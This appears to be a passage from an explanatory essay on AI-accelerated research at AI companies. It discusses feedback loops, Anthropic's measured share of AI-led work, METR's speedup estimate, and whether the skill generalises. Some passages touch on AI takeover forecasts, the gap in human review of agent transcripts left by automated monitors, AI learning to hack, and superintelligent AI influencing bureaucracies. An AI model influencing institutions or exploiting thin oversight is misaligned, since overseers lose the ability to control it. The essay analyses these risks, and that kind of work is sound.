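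Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was unconvinced. He expected growth to accelerate first, because companies could quickly develop AI products and use them in the months or years before much better versions existed. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that in November 2026 Christiano thought AIs might take over within six to twelve months. Todd had found no large effect on GDP that autumn, so if Christiano's warning is right, growth has very little time to accelerate first.

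### How research could run ahead of the economy

AI companies are the most important early adopters because they can use AI to make better AI. A company builds a model that is good at AI research and immediately uses it for its own research. Research speeds up, so the next model comes sooner and is better at research. After a few rounds, the company has a system far more capable than any its customers have learned to use.

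AI companies face few outside barriers to using AI in their own work. No regulator has to approve an AI that edits a company's own training code, and the company's staff are unusually good at using it.

Suppose that in the worked example AI doubles the pace of research once it has advanced 6 units. At the true pace of 1.5 units a year, it reaches that point in year 4. It then advances 3 units a year and reaches 10 units after 5.3 years instead of 6.7. That is 4.7 years earlier than forecasters who ignored the feedback expected, since they forecast 10 units in year 10. An ordinary firm that takes eight years to absorb the 6-unit system won't finish until year 12, almost seven years after the 10-unit system arrives.

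Cotra worried that companies might deliberately put only enough effort into products to keep going, and put off building a great personal assistant until the research had taken off, when it would be much easier. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he expected AI to need experience of real tasks. He also thought AI companies had already put far more work into products than they had hoped to.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examined whether the feedback could keep accelerating without any more computer chips. Better software makes the AI researchers more productive, but the easiest improvements come first, so later ones take more work. We can compare these two forces with a number, r, which is how many times software doubles in quality when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If AI does all the research, and software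 that is twice as good does twice as much of it, then:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

If one doubling takes 12 months and r is 1.5, the next takes 9.5 months, and progress keeps accelerating. With an r of 0.75, the next doubling takes 15 months, and progress slows down. Eth and Davidson concluded from past improvements that r is probably above 1. In one of their examples, image-recognition software in 2017 needed an eighteenth of the computing power it had needed in 2012 to get the same results.

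The past may be a poor guide because researchers made those improvements while their supply of computing power was growing. With a fixed supply, AI researchers could soon run out of computing power for experiments, and training each new system could still take months. Eth and Davidson replied that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments and training need. If an experiment needs half as much, a company can run twice as many on the same chips. They thought these limits would slow progress but not necessarily stop it from accelerating.

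### What Anthropic's figures show

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. In mid-2026 Claude was writing about 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Infobae reported in October that the share had passed 90% in September.

It is hard to infer research productivity from the amount of code written. Anthropic said its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–24. If coding is half of a researcher's work, the square-root formula that Cotra used would make each researcher about 2.8 times as productive. But AI may use more lines than a person would for the same job. If it uses twice as many, the code does only four times as much work, and researchers are only twice as productive. Some of the extra code also goes into products, or does things nobody would have bothered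 to program by hand. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

Anthropic has also tried to measure the research work itself, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Official job descriptions were no use for this. Epoch AI points out that the standard American database of occupations lists only 15 very broad tasks for computer research scientists.

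A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it AI did. Epoch AI devised the scale, which runs from no AI involvement to complete autonomy. At the level below complete autonomy, AI does most of the task from general instructions and people only supervise.

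By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

Claude rated work that Claude had done, which is an obvious weakness. The jump from 1% to 26% could also exaggerate how much AI improved. If many tasks were just below the level at which AI leads, a modest improvement could have pushed them all past it within a few months. The share could jump again soon for the same reason, or stall if the remaining tasks are much harder.

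Choosing what to try next may be one of the harder tasks. In an experiment that The Next Web describes, Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. But picking the next step is easier than picking a worthwhile project, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

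### An outside estimate

The main independent check is METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. METR staff spent eleven weeks there and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They found that the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and that date (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

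Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, in which case some of the acceleration would not be real, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The result also applies only to well-defined tasks.

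Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Forecasters seem to have underestimated AI's effect on research, much as they underestimated its test scores.

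Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it still considered a figure above 2 plausible.

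The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy counts it as dramatic acceleration if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks the company has already passed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) more cautiously called it plausible that the July models had crossed the early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

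Staff surveys are a weaker guide than either estimate. In a May review, METR (2026) warned that people find such questions hard to answer accurately, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It added that research could speed up substantially well before AI automated all of it.

The November findings changed some forecasts a great deal. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the odds of this happening before 2029 at 50%. Patel, who in December 2025 had expected AGI within a decade or two, now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz.

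### Narayanan's test

Narayanan had told Cotra that his views would change substantially if he saw AI companies let AI lead teams, make purchases and move large sums of money. Anthropic's figures are partial evidence of such a change. Claude leads a quarter of the research and development, and software does much of the checking. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August, of which an automatic monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. A second monitor picks out about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, and only about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. Staff also see the results of the work they assign, so human oversight extends beyond those 50 transcripts, but nobody at Anthropic can be reading most of what the agents do.

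But these figures don't cover purchasing or money, and leading a research task under supervision is a much smaller job than running a team. The evidence Cotra imagined also included sales staff, whose work is much more like work at ordinary firms than AI research is. On the evidence published so far, Anthropic has met the part of the test that is easiest for an AI company.

Narayanan's position is also harder to test than it appears. In the same conversation he predicted that the effect on the rest of the world would be gradual "no matter what happens inside AI companies". The best way to reconcile his two statements is probably that faster research alone wouldn't change his mind, but trust in AI across a whole business would. His doubts in Seoul about self-improving AI fit this reading. So does his prediction of no sudden change, which he made in September 2026, two months before METR's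 findings came out.

### Would the skill carry over?

An AI that is superb at AI research might still be poor at everything else. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that AI companies have little for it to practise on outside coding. The internet contains an enormous amount of actual code, but for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He says Claude can write persuasively about strategy for the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

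Reed doesn't think faster learning would solve this, because a system that needs a thousandth of the data still needs some. He also doubts that companies could simulate the missing data. Automated researchers would struggle to tell whether a simulated negotiation was realistic if they had never seen real ones. And some information, such as what customers will pay for a new product, doesn't exist until somebody offers them the product. A company working in isolation would therefore get a system that kept improving on the company's own tests but failed outside the company. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

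If Reed is right, an early breakthrough in automated research would bring other capabilities forward much less than forecasters such as Lifland and his colleagues expect. In the worked example, progress in AI research might double in speed while the skills firms need advanced at their old rate. Firms would get none of the extra 1.3 years the feedback seemed to provide.

Reed's argument is strongest if AI is developed in isolation, but today's AI companies have contact with the outside world. The AI Futures Project noted that ChatGPT alone was having a few hundred million conversations a day, which gives its makers some contact with almost every kind of office work, even if many business customers keep their data private. Reed's argument also doesn't establish how long learning outside the lab has to take. A new employee starts with no experience of her particular firm and learns what she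 needs on the job, and an AI might do the same. Reed answers that developers couldn't create an AI that learned this well without testing it on varied real problems, which is plausible but unproven.

Some dangerous skills need very little practice in the outside world. An AI can learn to hack by attacking computers and finding out at once whether each attack has worked. So Reed's objection could hold for running a company or winning an election but fail for hacking, which is one of the uses Cotra was worried about.

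Even if the skills carry over, external bottlenecks such as drug trials and factory construction remain. The AI Futures Project accepts that industry has more barriers, especially where AI needs robots and refitted factories. It expects superintelligent AI to help remove them, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. This might work, but officials who realised what was happening could just as well add more red tape.

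The research itself may also have bottlenecks. METR saw none that would clearly stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders have to take this largely on trust.

### Output, research or power

How much sooner a one-year head start in AI progress brings transformative AI depends on which of these effects we count as transformative. The pass-through figures in the table are again judgements.

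| What counts as transformative | Whose use matters | Likely pass-through | What could lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much faster growth in output | Most firms in most large industries | Anywhere from near 0 to above 1 | Fixed readiness dates, slow reorganisation |
| Automated AI research | A few AI companies | About 1, or more | Shortage of computing power for experiments |
| Decisive power over events | The first company, state or criminal group able to use AI this way | Close to 1 | Strong defences, or a government clampdown |

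In AI research, slow deployment cancels little of the effect of faster progress, almost by definition. AI companies use new models within days or weeks, so there is hardly any lag to grow. Pass-through rises above 1 if the early model also speeds up work on its successors. But a data centre full of excellent AI researchers isn't transformative until the systems it produces change output or power on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution.

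Power is different because slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from it, and may make things worse. Suppose hospitals will finish replacing their vulnerable software in 2031, and AI able to break into it arrives in 2029 instead of 2030. Hospitals are then exposed for two years instead of one. If they were waiting until 2031 to adopt a helpful AI, its arriving a year early wouldn't benefit them, but attackers can use the whole extra year.
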